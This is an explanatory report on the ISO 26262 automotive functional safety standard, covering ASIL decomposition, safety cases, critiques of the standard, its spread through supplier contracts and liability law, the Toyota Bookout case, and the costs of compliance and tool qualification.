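ASIL D work is demanding, so the standard allows engineers to split a requirement between two redundant parts, which can have lower ratings. This is called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts' ratings must add up to the original. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the original rating in brackets, so B(D) marks a part developed to ASIL B that helps to meet an ASIL D requirement.

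In a throttle, the program that calculates torque could be rated QM(D) and a separate monitor D(D). The torque program is large and changes with every engine, while the monitor only has to detect when the torque is dangerously wrong. Most of the code then doesn't need the strictest methods, and the safety argument depends on a small program that people can examine thoroughly.

All of this depends on the two parts being independent, meaning that no single cause can disable both. Becker and colleagues require that losing one part's power supply or communication path not affect the other's. Independence is harder to establish for software, because two programs written from the same mistaken specification will make the same mistake, even if separate teams write them carefully. Van Eikema Hommes observed that engineers using the American military standard may find it very hard to verify the independence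 of redundant software early in a project, when they have to assign the ratings. The same difficulty applies to ISO 26262.

After decomposition, the complete system must still meet the hardware targets for its original ASIL. Two ASIL B circuits can therefore make an ASIL D throttle only if the pair together meets the ASIL D targets.

### Tests, the safety case and release

Testing runs in the opposite order to design, from single software units to the complete vehicle. Engineers link each requirement to a test that could show that the product fails it. They also introduce faults deliberately, for example by cutting the signal from a pedal sensor, and measure whether the car reaches the right safe state in time. Validation in a real vehicle comes last and can expose mistakes in the original ratings. If engineers assumed in the HARA that nine drivers in ten could control a surge, they can check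 this by having drivers experience one on a test track.

The company then assembles the safety case, the written argument that the system is acceptably safe, using the documents from every earlier stage as evidence. An assessor, whose independence increases with the ASIL, carries out the functional safety assessment and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The company should release the design for production only after this assessment.

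Van Eikema Hommes had doubts about the safety case, which in ISO 26262 mostly demonstrates that the company followed the process. Elsewhere in safety engineering, the term often means a quantitative argument that the system itself is safe. The 2016 report also repeats a warning from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to collect evidence in favour and overlook the rest. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) had suggested that reviewers do their own hazard analysis and compare the results, instead of checking whether the safety case is correct. That would cost more, but it could find a hazard that nobody in the company had thought of, which reviewers could hardly do from the company's own file.

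### What the Volpe Center's reviewer thought of the standard

Van Eikema Hommes assessed ISO 26262 twice for the Volpe Center. The first review, presented in 2012, used the 2009 public draft. The 2016 report used the final draft, which committee experts said was technically identical to the published edition. It also compared the standard with five other sets of rules, including DO-178C and the military standard MIL-STD-882E. Both reviews judged the standard's instructions to engineers, and neither measured whether cars had become safer.

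The 2012 paper *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* was largely favourable. It praised the requirements for safety management and a safety culture, on the grounds that major accidents in complex systems come more from how organisations design, build and operate them than from failing components. It also approved of treating safety as a property of the whole system that engineers must plan for from the start, and called these "much-needed and very positive steps".

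The criticism begins with how engineers deal with the hazards they find. Under MIL-STD-882E, they should preferably remove a hazard by design, then reduce the risk by altering the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, training and protective equipment. ISO 26262 allows the first two, which the 2012 review counted as an advance on IEC 61508. But its detailed instructions are nearly all about safety mechanisms, which detect a failure and limit its effects. For a parking assistant that can request torque, the standard gives plenty of guidance on a monitor that catches excessive requests, but little that would lead an engineer to design an assistant that can't request more torque than it needs to crawl. Every added monitor is also another part that can fail and that someone has to analyse.

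Van Eikema Hommes, drawing on Leveson's work, argued that most accidents involving software come from flawed or missing requirements rather than from programmers' errors in implementing them. The methods in Part 6, the standard's software rules, are mainly good at finding programmers' errors. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the driver presses both pedals and the brake override starts, but then another system in the car requests more torque and the controller supplies it. No component has failed. If nobody specified how the controller should handle such a request, the program can pass every coverage test and the car will still accelerate. Becker's team did write that requirement, but it was one of the 89 that came from outside the standard's concept stage. They thought later stages of ISO 26262 might have caught such gaps, but that would depend on an engineer thinking of the situation.

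The standard recommends failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, which are 50 to 60 years old and were made for mechanical systems whose parts broke. Van Eikema Hommes recommended investigating a newer method, Leveson's system theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control, and analysts use it to work out when a correct or incorrect command would be dangerous and what could lead to it. In the series hybrid, STPA identified 1,104 possible causes of unsafe commands, about 60 per cent of which were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle. Failure mode analysis of the same throttle listed 90 potential causes. The two methods count different things, so these totals don't mean that STPA is twelve times better, and Van Eikema Hommes had published on STPA and was not a neutral judge of it. The 2016 report says that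 STPA had seldom been applied to cars and that its results depend on how well the analyst knows the system.

Both reviews also criticised the ratings as subjective. Experts estimate them when data are missing, and people are poor at judging the probability of rare events. The 2016 report gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a car's distance from the one ahead. A driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved ramp with the system switched on, and the radar stops detecting the car in front. A crash could be fatal, so the severity is S3. But cars seldom spend time on such ramps (E2), and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver assistance function as easy to control (C0 or C1). Together these ratings give QM, so the standard would require no safety work for a potentially fatal hazard. The report acknowledges that other situations might still raise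 the rating. But it objects that nobody had shown that drivers cope, and that accidents in highly automated cockpits suggest people who share control with a machine often don't.

The proposed remedy was to rate by severity alone, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. This amounts to assuming that the car is always in the dangerous situation and that the driver can never help. It would stop engineers from using guesses about traffic and drivers to justify a low rating for a deadly hazard. It would also make the standard much stricter. Only one of the 12 combinations that include S3 now gives ASIL D. If S3 always meant ASIL D, the other 11 would too, including three that are now QM.

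There are good reasons to keep exposure and controllability. Almost any part of a car can contribute to a death in some situation, and a rating that puts a tail light on a level with the brakes doesn't help engineers decide where to focus. Controllability also rewards good design, since a company can earn a lower rating by making a power steering motor too weak to overpower the driver. Cost matters too. According to the 2016 report, some people in the industry feared higher costs, while others expected mass production to absorb them. That expectation is more convincing for engineering hours, which a company can spread over a million cars, than for a second processor, which it has to buy for every car.

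By 2016 Van Eikema Hommes had settled on a milder proposal for hardware, which was to use severity alone where valid statistics don't exist and to run experiments to collect better data. In the report, severity alone was still enough for software. The hardware exception would apply widely, however, because the Volpe team found no public data on controllability, and engineers carry out an early HARA before they have a finished design to test with drivers.

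Inconsistent ratings are also a commercial problem. The 2012 review reported that carmakers gave different ratings to the same component from a supplier, and that a company's rating affected its legal liability and development costs. A carmaker that honestly rates a hazard as ASIL D may have to compete with one that has convinced itself the same hazard is only ASIL B. Van Eikema Hommes wanted carmakers and suppliers to standardise their ratings, perhaps with the government's help, but warned against fixing one rating for each component, because a sensor that is harmless in a seat heater may be critical in a throttle.

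## 2011 to 2018: how the standard spread without a legal mandate

Neither the United States nor the European Union required carmakers to follow ISO 26262 when the first edition came out in November 2011, yet it spread quickly. In its October 2014 notice, NHTSA wrote that "some" carmakers had started to follow the standard's principles. *Electronic Systems Performance in Passenger Motor Vehicles* (2015), NHTSA's report to Congress, repeated the passage fourteen months later but changed "some" to "most". NHTSA based its view on private discussions with carmakers and large suppliers, industry conferences and standards meetings, and public comments, so it relied largely on what companies said about their own practices.

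An earlier count comes from Automotive IQ's *Exclusive Survey Results*, published for a Munich conference on the standard in March 2013. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents, including all those based in Europe, said their company had begun to implement ISO 26262. Of the companies that had begun, 20 per cent had fully implemented it, 44 per cent had mostly done so and 36 per cent were just starting.

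The survey went to over 600 people, but very few can have answered. The smallest share is 3.85 per cent (1 in 26) in one question and 3.57 per cent (1 in 28) in another. The implementation figures fit 25 companies, of which five would have finished implementing the standard. Respondents probably also knew the standard better than most of the industry, since four in five said their company dealt with ASIL D. The survey is therefore only rough evidence that many companies had started and few had finished.

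The respondents' comments are more informative than the percentages. One wrote that the standard was "mainly requested by our customers", who were unsure at first how to deal with it. Another said it had eased relations between carmakers and suppliers. A third complained that there was no indication of how certification would work or who would ensure compliance.

### What carmakers put in their contracts

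Carmakers were writing ISO 26262 into development contracts before the first edition came into force, according to a paper by Ekkehard Helmig, published by the conference organiser IQPC. Helmig is a German lawyer who has long advised car suppliers. A supplier that refused such a clause risked losing the order, so the standard was effectively mandatory for these companies.

The standard requires companies that share development work to agree on who does what, usually in a document called a development interface agreement. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese (who worked for Ford in Cologne), Hatebur and colleagues, describes what the agreement contains. For each safety document, it specifies which company writes it and when it is due. It also specifies whether the supplier hands the document over or only shows it on its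 own premises, and how closely the carmaker will review it, from a spot check to formal approval. ISO 26262 doesn't specify how to divide the technical work, so each pair of companies has to negotiate this.

Suppose a carmaker has rated uncontrolled propulsion ASIL D and orders a throttle controller from a tier 1 supplier. The carmaker gives the supplier the safety requirements that follow from its hazard analysis. The supplier agrees to turn them into hardware and software requirements, and to let the carmaker's engineers read these before the first prototypes. The supplier also needs a processor with suitable diagnostics, so it makes a similar agreement with a chipmaker, or buys a chip that its maker has already developed to ISO 26262 using assumed requirements. The chipmaker follows the standard because of a rating that the carmaker chose.

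Suppliers don't always learn the reasons for the requirements they are given. *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020), a study for NHTSA, found that a car supplier may not see the full hazard analysis or even know the full purpose of the part it is making. The carmaker remains solely responsible for functional safety at the vehicle level.

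The carmaker can also send a team to assess the supplier. The supplier must give the team access to the relevant information and tools, and the team recommends whether to accept the supplier's work. Frese and colleagues advised assessors to concentrate on engineering documents for the actual product, rather than rely only on process descriptions or presentations. Assessors would compare each of the carmaker's safety requirements with the supplier's version to catch misunderstandings, and spot-check the more detailed work. Ford had tried this approach in pilot projects on chassis electronics and driver assistance, so the paper is evidence of one carmaker's view of a good assessment, not of usual industry practice.

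Contracts could also require more than a supplier was able to do. In Automotive IQ's interview *The Legal Implications of ISO 26262*, Helmig said many small suppliers lacked the people and money for functional safety work. He also criticised companies that saved money by no longer inspecting the parts they received. A supplier without enough people or money can still sign the agreement and produce the documents.

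Customer contracts are the best-supported explanation for the standard's spread among suppliers. The timing fits, it is clear how contracts would spread the standard, and at least one supplier in the 2013 survey named them as the main reason. But contracts don't explain why carmakers themselves wanted the standard. Carmakers had helped to write it, partly for legal reasons.

### "State of the art" in German and European law

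Apart from any contract claim, an injured person in Germany can sue a manufacturer in two main ways, for negligence under the Civil Code or under the Product Liability Act. The act is based on a 1985 European directive and does not require fault. Legal 500's *Germany Product Liability* explains that a product is defective under the act if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect, and that the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage.

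These laws do not tell engineers how to design a throttle, so courts have to decide what a careful manufacturer would have done. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a demanding test in June 2009, in a case about an airbag that went off without a collision. According to Helmig's summary of the ruling, a manufacturer must take every safety measure that is objectively necessary and reasonable, starting with the concept and design. The measures must match the state of the art in science and engineering when the product goes on sale, and a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to industry custom.

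*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes ISO 26262 as a more or less complete compilation of the current state of technology in functional safety. A carmaker that ignored the standard would have to persuade a court that its own methods were at least as good.

However, following ISO 26262 does not guarantee that a company will win in court. The Product Liability Act also uses the phrase "state of the art", but its defence applies only if science and technology at the time of sale were not advanced enough for anyone to detect the defect. A company can comply with the standard and still miss a defect that others could have found. Helmig added that the standard lets engineers assume how drivers will behave without consulting research on driver behaviour, whereas the court's test includes the state of science.

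A company's own safety file can also be used against it in court. Helmig describes an engine controller that fails at high speed and switches to emergency mode, leaving the driver to get from the fast lane to the hard shoulder through truck traffic. Helmig reports that such a defect had been rated only ASIL A, whereas the Volpe Center's analysts rated loss of power ASIL D. The company would have to justify the ASIL A rating in court. Helmig thought functional safety managers might be personally liable for what they had confirmed, possibly under criminal law, and recommended that companies insure them. This risk gives the engineers who sign the documents a strong reason to want a complete file, though that isn't quite the same as wanting a safe car.

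American law is less uniform. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, only some states allow a defence based on the state of technology, but a manufacturer's case is much stronger if it can show it matched or exceeded the industry's best practices. However, American suppliers have their own duty to report safety problems to NHTSA, and Helmig believed they might be deterred from claiming to work to the standard because doing so could expose them to reporting more than they would like.

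It is hard to tell how much liability contributed to adoption. The airbag ruling came more than two years before the standard, so it can't show that a court would punish a company for ignoring ISO 26262. Companies were acting on their lawyers' predictions, and lawyers who advise on liability have a professional interest in stressing it. The 2013 survey found that every European respondent had started adopting the standard, which is consistent with a stronger legal incentive there. But only about three respondents in the whole survey had not started, and European companies had also led the drafting, which could also explain the result.

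The EU's revised Product Liability Directive came too late to affect the standard's early spread, but it will strengthen the incentive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), courts will be able to presume a product defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least probable. They will also be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible enough. A carmaker without good development records will find it harder to rebut such a presumption.

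### Toyota and the Bookout verdict

In the most famous dispute over car software, drivers in the United States said their Toyotas had sped up on their own. Toyota blamed loose floor mats and sticking pedals, and recalled cars for both. In 2010 NHTSA brought in NASA engineers to investigate whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NHTSA later told Congress that the engineers had exposed the electronics to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, and the throttle had not opened. NHTSA also studied the cars' data recorders to see whether drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

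In February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that the investigation had found no electronic cause (Middleboro Review, *Embedded Expert*, 2013). The public could easily take this to mean that the software was sound. Michael Barr, a software expert who later testified against Toyota, pointed out that NASA had not found a software defect that caused the acceleration, but had not ruled one out either (Center for Auto Safety, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, 2013).

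Barr got the chance to look for one after a crash in Oklahoma. In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when she could not stop the car. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks up to 100 feet long, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The car continued down the ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and her friend Barbara Schwarz died.

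At the trial in October 2013, Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Barr, who had examined the throttle's source code, told the jury that a malfunction in the main processor could open the throttle while the engine otherwise ran normally, and that none of the car's fail-safes would reliably catch it. The plaintiffs also argued that the software did not conform to industry standards, according to *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration lawsuit ends in landmark verdict*, an account by Beasley Allen, a law firm on their side.

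The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family. International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault* reported that it was the first jury to accept that electronics had made a Toyota accelerate. The jury also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed punitive damages, but Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set them. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials, but none had involved Barr's software claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

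Engineers still disagree about whether the jury was right. David Cummings, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), argued that finding bugs in a program does not prove that one of them caused a particular crash. He thought the testimony sounded convincing but failed technical scrutiny, and that the jury had reached an "apparently incorrect conclusion". Jurors in a civil case have to decide what is more likely than not, and those who cannot read code have little basis for rejecting the opinion of an expert who has found real faults in it and believes they caused the accident.

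Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Barr was the plaintiffs' expert, and Cummings disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company after he reviewed the trial. Beasley Allen alleges that Toyota withheld important source code from NASA, which could explain why NASA missed the fault, but the firm had a stake in the case. A software fault of this kind may leave no physical trace, so evidence from the crash could not settle the argument. The verdict therefore shows that a carmaker can lose a case over its software, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the crash.

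Toyota later settled most of the pending cases. In March 2014 it also agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a federal wire fraud charge, though that case concerned its public statements about floor mats and pedals, not its software. Philip Koopman, a software safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had also testified for the plaintiffs. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), he wrote that the affair had raised the bar for future cars, "at least for now".

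The Toyota affair probably strengthened the case for ISO 26262, but it did not start the standard's spread. The Camry was six years older than the first edition, so nobody could have expected its designers to follow it. The verdict came seven months after the Munich conference for which Automotive IQ reported that nearly 90 per cent of respondents' companies had begun implementing the standard. The drivers' complaints came earlier, but drafting was well under way by then. After 2013, a carmaker's lawyers could point to a case in which outsiders had read the source code and described it to a jury. An engineer who wanted time and money for the standard's safety work could use the same example.

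### Why the United States did not require it

In 2014, American law did not require carmakers to follow a defined safety process, write a safety argument or obtain a certificate (Koopman, 2014, *NHTSA request for comment on automotive safety and security standards*). Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2012 to examine whether car electronics needed new safety standards, and the agency was asking the public questions that included the pros and cons of a process such as ISO 26262. Koopman urged a mailing list of safety engineers to respond if they wanted the law to change.

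The forty organisations and individuals that replied included ten industry associations, seven suppliers, three carmakers, ten individuals, five universities and two advocacy groups. Of the eighteen comments on ISO 26262 as the industry's standard, ten agreed with it, seven agreed with caveats and one disagreed. Support for using the standard was broad, but companies that liked it could still oppose making it law.

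The supplier TRW told NHTSA that it would be difficult to make the standard mandatory, even though TRW's chief engineer for system safety had led the American advisory group during the drafting. The work depends on the product and its safety goals, so two companies can apply the standard properly and get different results. An inspector would then have trouble deciding whether a company had broken the law. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents suppliers, called any mandate premature. It preferred guidance, which would give companies experience and might lead to requirements later. The carmakers' main trade association warned that rules based on current technology could hinder later advances.

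These companies had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but TRW's objection is serious because the Volpe Center's reviewer had found that carmakers gave different ratings to the same component. TRW suggested that NHTSA could supply data to make the ratings more objective, which would also remove one of the obstacles to a mandate.

Some respondents wanted the government to do more. One suggested that NHTSA model itself on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs, and another wanted close scrutiny of how companies would show that they complied with software standards. NHTSA replied that it has no power to approve products. It doubted that it could review the code of every model variant in time, and it knew of no data showing that government approval made electronics safer than self-certification did.

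NHTSA concluded that there was no clear need for immediate new regulations beyond those it was already working on. It also found that the industry was already adopting ISO 26262 voluntarily. The agency left the question of further regulation open and asked Congress to clarify whether it had the authority to set standards for safety processes.

The possibility of regulation may have encouraged companies to adopt the standard, since wide voluntary use is a good argument against a compulsory standard. Little direct evidence supports this, and most respondents in the 2013 survey had started adopting it before NHTSA asked its questions.

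Rules elsewhere sometimes came closer to a mandate. The United Nations vehicle regulations, which Europe and many other countries apply, mostly cover components, and Helmig did not regard them as general safety requirements. Ward noted that the UN rules on brakes and steering do not require ISO 26262. But two suppliers, Continental and Schaeffler, told NHTSA that carmakers needed reproducible hazard analyses to satisfy foreign regulations that refer to international standards. In 2017 China issued a national version of ISO 26262, GB/T 34590. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which becomes binding only if something else, such as a mandatory standard or a contract, refers to it. A carmaker selling worldwide therefore had reasons to keep ISO 26262 records even where the standard was optional.

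### Trucks, which the first edition left out

Trucks offer a partial comparison. Their makers faced similar product liability law and used similar electronics, but no edition of ISO 26262 applied to them until 2018. Kellom and colleagues studied the truck industry in 2015 and 2016, interviewing three manufacturers, three suppliers, a body builder and three organisations representing users for about 45 minutes each.

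The companies studied did plenty of safety engineering but had no common standard. They used their own procedures, often with hazard analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, and two of the suppliers still followed the general standard IEC 61508. Some were moving towards ISO 26262 faster than others. Suppliers that also sold to carmakers already applied it to some extent, which suggests that carmakers' demands had spread into a market where the standard did not yet apply.

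Truck makers also have less control over their suppliers. A carmaker usually gives its suppliers detailed requirements. In the truck industry, a supplier often develops a product before selling it to the manufacturer, and the final customer may choose the engine, transmission and brakes. A buyer's specification for a single tractor unit can run to five pages and include the mattress in the sleeping cab. This makes it harder for a truck maker to impose one safety process on parts that it did not commission and that its customer chose.

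Scania, a Swedish truck maker, tried out part of the standard in 2012 on a system that estimates and displays the fuel level. If the display is wrong, the truck may run out of fuel unexpectedly, which stops the engine and cuts the power steering. Scania could reuse much of its existing safety work, including its hazard analysis. The main gap was the rigorous documentation that an ISO 26262 safety case needs, which Scania had never produced before. At Volvo, a student thesis in 2015 examined the hardware of an engine brake and concluded that the company could make it comply without great expense. The thesis recommended an additional switch so that the system could still turn the brake off after a fault.

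The comparison supports the view that strong customers matter, but it cannot isolate their effect. Truck makers had a good reason not to adopt a standard that excluded their products, and a court would have had less reason to treat it as the state of the art for trucks. They also had fewer vehicles over which to spread the cost. Americans bought about 415,000 medium and heavy trucks in 2014, compared with more than 16 million cars and light trucks. Some truck companies that started early may have been preparing for the 2018 edition. The study's sample of ten interviews is also small, and Volvo was a subcontractor on the study.

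### The reasons companies give now

Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) gives more recent figures. Among respondents who had to comply with ISO 26262, 52 per cent said customers required it, 32 per cent cited a market requirement and 13 per cent an internal one. Perforce collected 466 anonymous responses to the whole survey between September and December 2025. The company sells tools that help programmers comply with such standards, and the report recommends such tools, so the company has an interest in showing that the standard matters.

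The ranking of the reasons also reversed within a year. In the previous survey, about 45 per cent of respondents cited the market and about 40 per cent cited customers. The share citing the market then fell by 13 percentage points, while the share citing customers rose by 12. The car industry's reasons for following a standard are unlikely to have changed that much in twelve months. A different mix of respondents is a more likely explanation, because suppliers tend to cite customers and carmakers tend to cite the market.

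That difference fits the earlier evidence about contracts. Only about one respondent in eight cited an internal rule, so few attributed the work mainly to their own company's choice. Perforce also reports that customers want individual components developed to ASIL D so they can use them anywhere. A supplier may therefore have to meet the strictest rating before anyone has analysed the vehicle its part will go into.

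The survey is less informative about carmakers. No larger company above them writes ISO 26262 into their contracts, and few car buyers ask about it. When a carmaker's engineers cite a "market requirement", they could mean competitors' practice, foreign regulations or the fear of a lawsuit, and the survey does not distinguish between these.

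## What compliance costs, and how companies reduce the cost

A supplier that accepts ISO 26262 in a contract has to price the extra work with little reliable information. No published study seems to have measured how much the standard added to the cost of real car projects. Most public figures come from companies that sell tools, ready-made components or engineering help, which benefit if customers think that doing the work alone is expensive. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway suggest that better data are scarce because private firms hold the records and may refuse to release them, for fear of helping competitors or people who want to sue.

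### How much effort each rating adds

The simplest estimates multiply the effort of an ordinary project by a factor that depends on the ASIL. Beecher gives a set of factors in *ISO 26262 Compliance* but doesn't explain where they come from. Beecher's company, New Eagle, sells vehicle control units and help with the standard. In *Functional Safety*, the Swiss engineering firm Solcept offers rules of thumb derived from the few estimates it could find.

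| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beecher (a functional system = 1) | 1.5–3 | 2–4 | 5–8 | 10 or more |
| Solcept ("normal" development = 1) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Solcept, recalculated so that QM = 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The two sets are not independent, because Solcept used Beecher's factors along with several for aircraft software. Beecher also writes that cost may rise as much as tenfold with each step from ASIL A to D. That would make ASIL D up to a thousand times as expensive as ASIL A, which doesn't fit the factors on the same page.

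The extra effort ISO 26262 requires depends heavily on a company's existing practices. Solcept estimates that ordinary quality management (QM) takes 3 times the effort of development without it, because it involves written requirements, reviews and tests that many companies skip. A company that already does these things would need 2.3 times its usual effort for ASIL D, and one that doesn't would need 7 times. Some of what companies call the cost of ISO 26262 is therefore the cost of engineering practices they should have had anyway.

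Solcept also estimates that ASIL D software takes 400 to 2,500 hours of work per thousand lines of code, again based on figures for aircraft software. At that rate, a 10,000-line throttle monitor would take 4,000 to 25,000 hours, a range too wide to base a price quote on.

Academic estimates are lower, though they predate ISO 26262. *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) examines the general standard IEC 61508 using COCOMO II, a model that predicts the effort of a software project from past results. The model multiplies effort by 0.82 if a failure would be a slight inconvenience and by 1.26 if it would endanger lives, so the life-endangering software takes about 54 per cent more effort. Better-organised companies need less effort, with each step up a five-level scale of process maturity saving 7 to 10 per cent on a program of 100,000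 lines.

*The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) summarises a paper by Benediktsson, which estimated that SIL 3 software takes about 1.7 times the normal effort. Benediktsson's paper also found that a company near the top of the maturity scale could write such software with no more effort than a company at the bottom needs for ordinary software. Safety work still adds effort for the more mature company, which would need less for ordinary software. *Safe Software* (Wong, Demel and colleagues, 2011) reviewed five other safety standards and several projects, and likewise concluded that mature processes and suitable tools save money.

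### Where the effort goes

Staff time is probably the largest expense. Tuxera's *Functional safety development* estimates that a basic TCP/IP stack, the software that lets a controller communicate over a network, takes four or five full-time engineers at least two years, plus one or two safety and quality specialists who work independently of them. The engineers need experience in functional safety or extensive training before they can make progress. The estimate includes designing and writing the software, so it doesn't isolate the extra cost of safety. Tuxera also sells a ready-made stack that it says saves customers this effort. There seems to be no separate public figure for training.

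Documents are expensive mainly because the product keeps changing. When a test fails and a programmer corrects the code, someone has to find which other parts depend on it, repeat their tests and update the links between requirements, design and results. *ISO 26262 a Pain in the ASIL*, published by LDRA, which sells software for tracking these links, acknowledges that engineers can do this by hand but says automation helps a great deal. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes safety cases as typically manual, expensive and prone to error. It mentions a 200-page preliminary safety case for a system that tracks traffic on airport surfaces.

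*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) breaks down the cost of certifying a hypothetical controller for an automatic emergency brake. The largest part is analyzing how each piece of hardware can fail and whether the diagnostics would detect it, which typically takes six to twelve months of expert work. The paper also counts recertification after software updates as a cost that grows with the vehicle's lifetime, so a carmaker that sends updates over the air pays for some of this work repeatedly.

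The main cost of extra hardware recurs with every car. In Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262's Importance Widens Beyond Automotive*, Ron DiGiuseppe of the chip design company Synopsys lists additions that consumer chips don't need, such as parity checks on control logic and an extra processor to manage faults. ASIL D chips may also run two processor cores in lockstep, where both execute the same instruction and the hardware compares the results at every cycle. The second core does no additional work for the customer. There are no public estimates of how much this hardware adds to the price of a car.

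Testing is usually said to account for half of all engineering cost in safety-critical systems. The figure comes from Jeff Gray, chief executive of the test tools company CertTech, in Embedded Computing Design's *The growing importance of ISO 26262 tool qualification for automotive software vendors*. Gray supports it only by saying that any seasoned manager would agree. Even if the figure is right, only part of it is due to ISO 26262, because carmakers and suppliers tested their products before the standard was published in 2011.

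Assessment is the least documented cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Adding Safety Into Automotive Design*, Kurt Shuler of ArterisIP, which designs parts of chips for other companies, says that at least half of an assessment concerns people and processes. Assessors may ask an engineer what happens after someone reports a bug, and how the engineer knows the fix went into the right release. A company therefore pays for its own engineers' time as well as the assessor's.

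### When a tool needs evidence of its own

A compiler error can turn a correct throttle program into a dangerous one. A faulty test tool can do similar harm by reporting that a program passed when it failed. Companies justify their trust in such tools in four steps.

1. Engineers ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it couldn't, the tool needs no further evidence.
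2. If it could, they judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the error. The likelihood can be high, medium or low.
3. This gives a tool confidence level (TCL). A high chance of catching the error means TCL1, a medium chance TCL2 and a low chance TCL3. Despite the name, TCL3 is the level at which the company needs the most evidence.
4. At TCL1 no qualification is necessary. At TCL2 and TCL3 the company chooses among four kinds of evidence, with the ASIL of the product affecting the choice: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the tool's maker developed it, validation with tests, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard.

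Suppose the throttle team tests the compiled program thoroughly on the same processor that will go into the car. It would probably notice a compiler error, so the compiler is TCL1. Another team uses the same compiler for the car but tests its program only on an office computer, with a different compiler. That team has little chance of noticing an error in the first compiler, so for them it is TCL3. *Tool Qualification in Compliance with ISO 26262* (Bagnara, 2021) describes a similar example, in which a company that leaves out some tests because it uses a program to check code against the MISRA C rules needs stronger evidence that the checker works.

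Validation means running the tool on examples with known answers. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats its verification tool as a black box and uses a limited set of tests. It considers this sufficient because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every possible case.

### A market for qualified tools

A compiler maker can do most of this work once and sell the results to all its customers. IAR, which sells pre-certified compilers, estimates in *Functional safety* that a customer validating its own compiler would need two to four engineers for six to twelve months, at a cost of $306,734 to $613,468. The precision is misleading, because the two figures are two and four average American salaries for a full year. Two engineers working for six months would cost half the lower figure. The estimate also leaves out the cost of outside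 assessors. A company whose own tests put the compiler at TCL1 would not need to spend the money.

The economic argument holds even if the figures are unreliable. If 50 customers each spent $300,000 validating the same compiler, they would spend $15 million in total. If the compiler maker instead spends $600,000 validating it and charges each customer $30,000, the maker takes in $1.5 million and each customer saves $270,000. The maker also knows the compiler better than its customers do and already has tests for it.

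This market appeared quickly. Richardson (2012) presented *Reduce Cost of ISO 26262 Compliance while Driving Productivity Gains* at a conference in Toulouse three months after the standard's first edition came out. Tool makers now sell certificates, as well as qualification kits containing tests that customers run themselves. The compiler maker HighTec replaced its certificate with a kit in 2016, according to HighTec's *Qkit*. LDRA sells both. It says a certificate is enough for most uses of its tools, but a customer using a TCL2 tool at ASIL D must also validate the tool in the customer's own environment. LDRA sells the sample software for this validation.

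Tool certificates cannot cover everything, because the confidence level depends on how the customer uses the tool. Bagnara concludes that the user remains responsible and calls boasting about certified tools a "marketing hoax". That label is too harsh if the certificate comes with test results that the customer can reuse, but fair if the customer files the certificate without reading its conditions. Qt's *Tool Qualification vs Product Certification*, which promotes a certified code checker, also warns buyers that much of the responsibility stays with them. In Perforce's 2026 survey, 15 per cent of respondents still found qualifying tools challenging.

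### How chip makers spread their safety work

Chip makers spread their costs in the same way, by developing generic parts such as microcontrollers as "safety elements out of context". *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) describes this procedure. The chip maker does the design, failure analysis and testing once, for an assumed system, and lists its assumptions in a safety manual for customers.

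The maker of a microcontroller that could go into an electronic throttle might assume that an external watchdog will restart the chip if it freezes, that the customer's software will test the memory every time the car starts, and that the system can tolerate a fault for a tenth of a second. With these assumptions, it calculates that the diagnostics catch 99 per cent of dangerous failures. A throttle team that leaves out the watchdog to save money can no longer rely on that figure. The team also has to check that the throttle reaches a safe state in time and that the chip maker's definition of a dangerous failure matches the team's own safety goals.

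If an assumption doesn't fit, the team has to do an impact analysis, as *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) describes for a piece of open-source software. The team may have to add a safety mechanism, persuade the supplier to change the part, or choose a different part. A rushed team could skip checking the assumptions and put the supplier's documents in its file, which would look much the same as if the team had checked.

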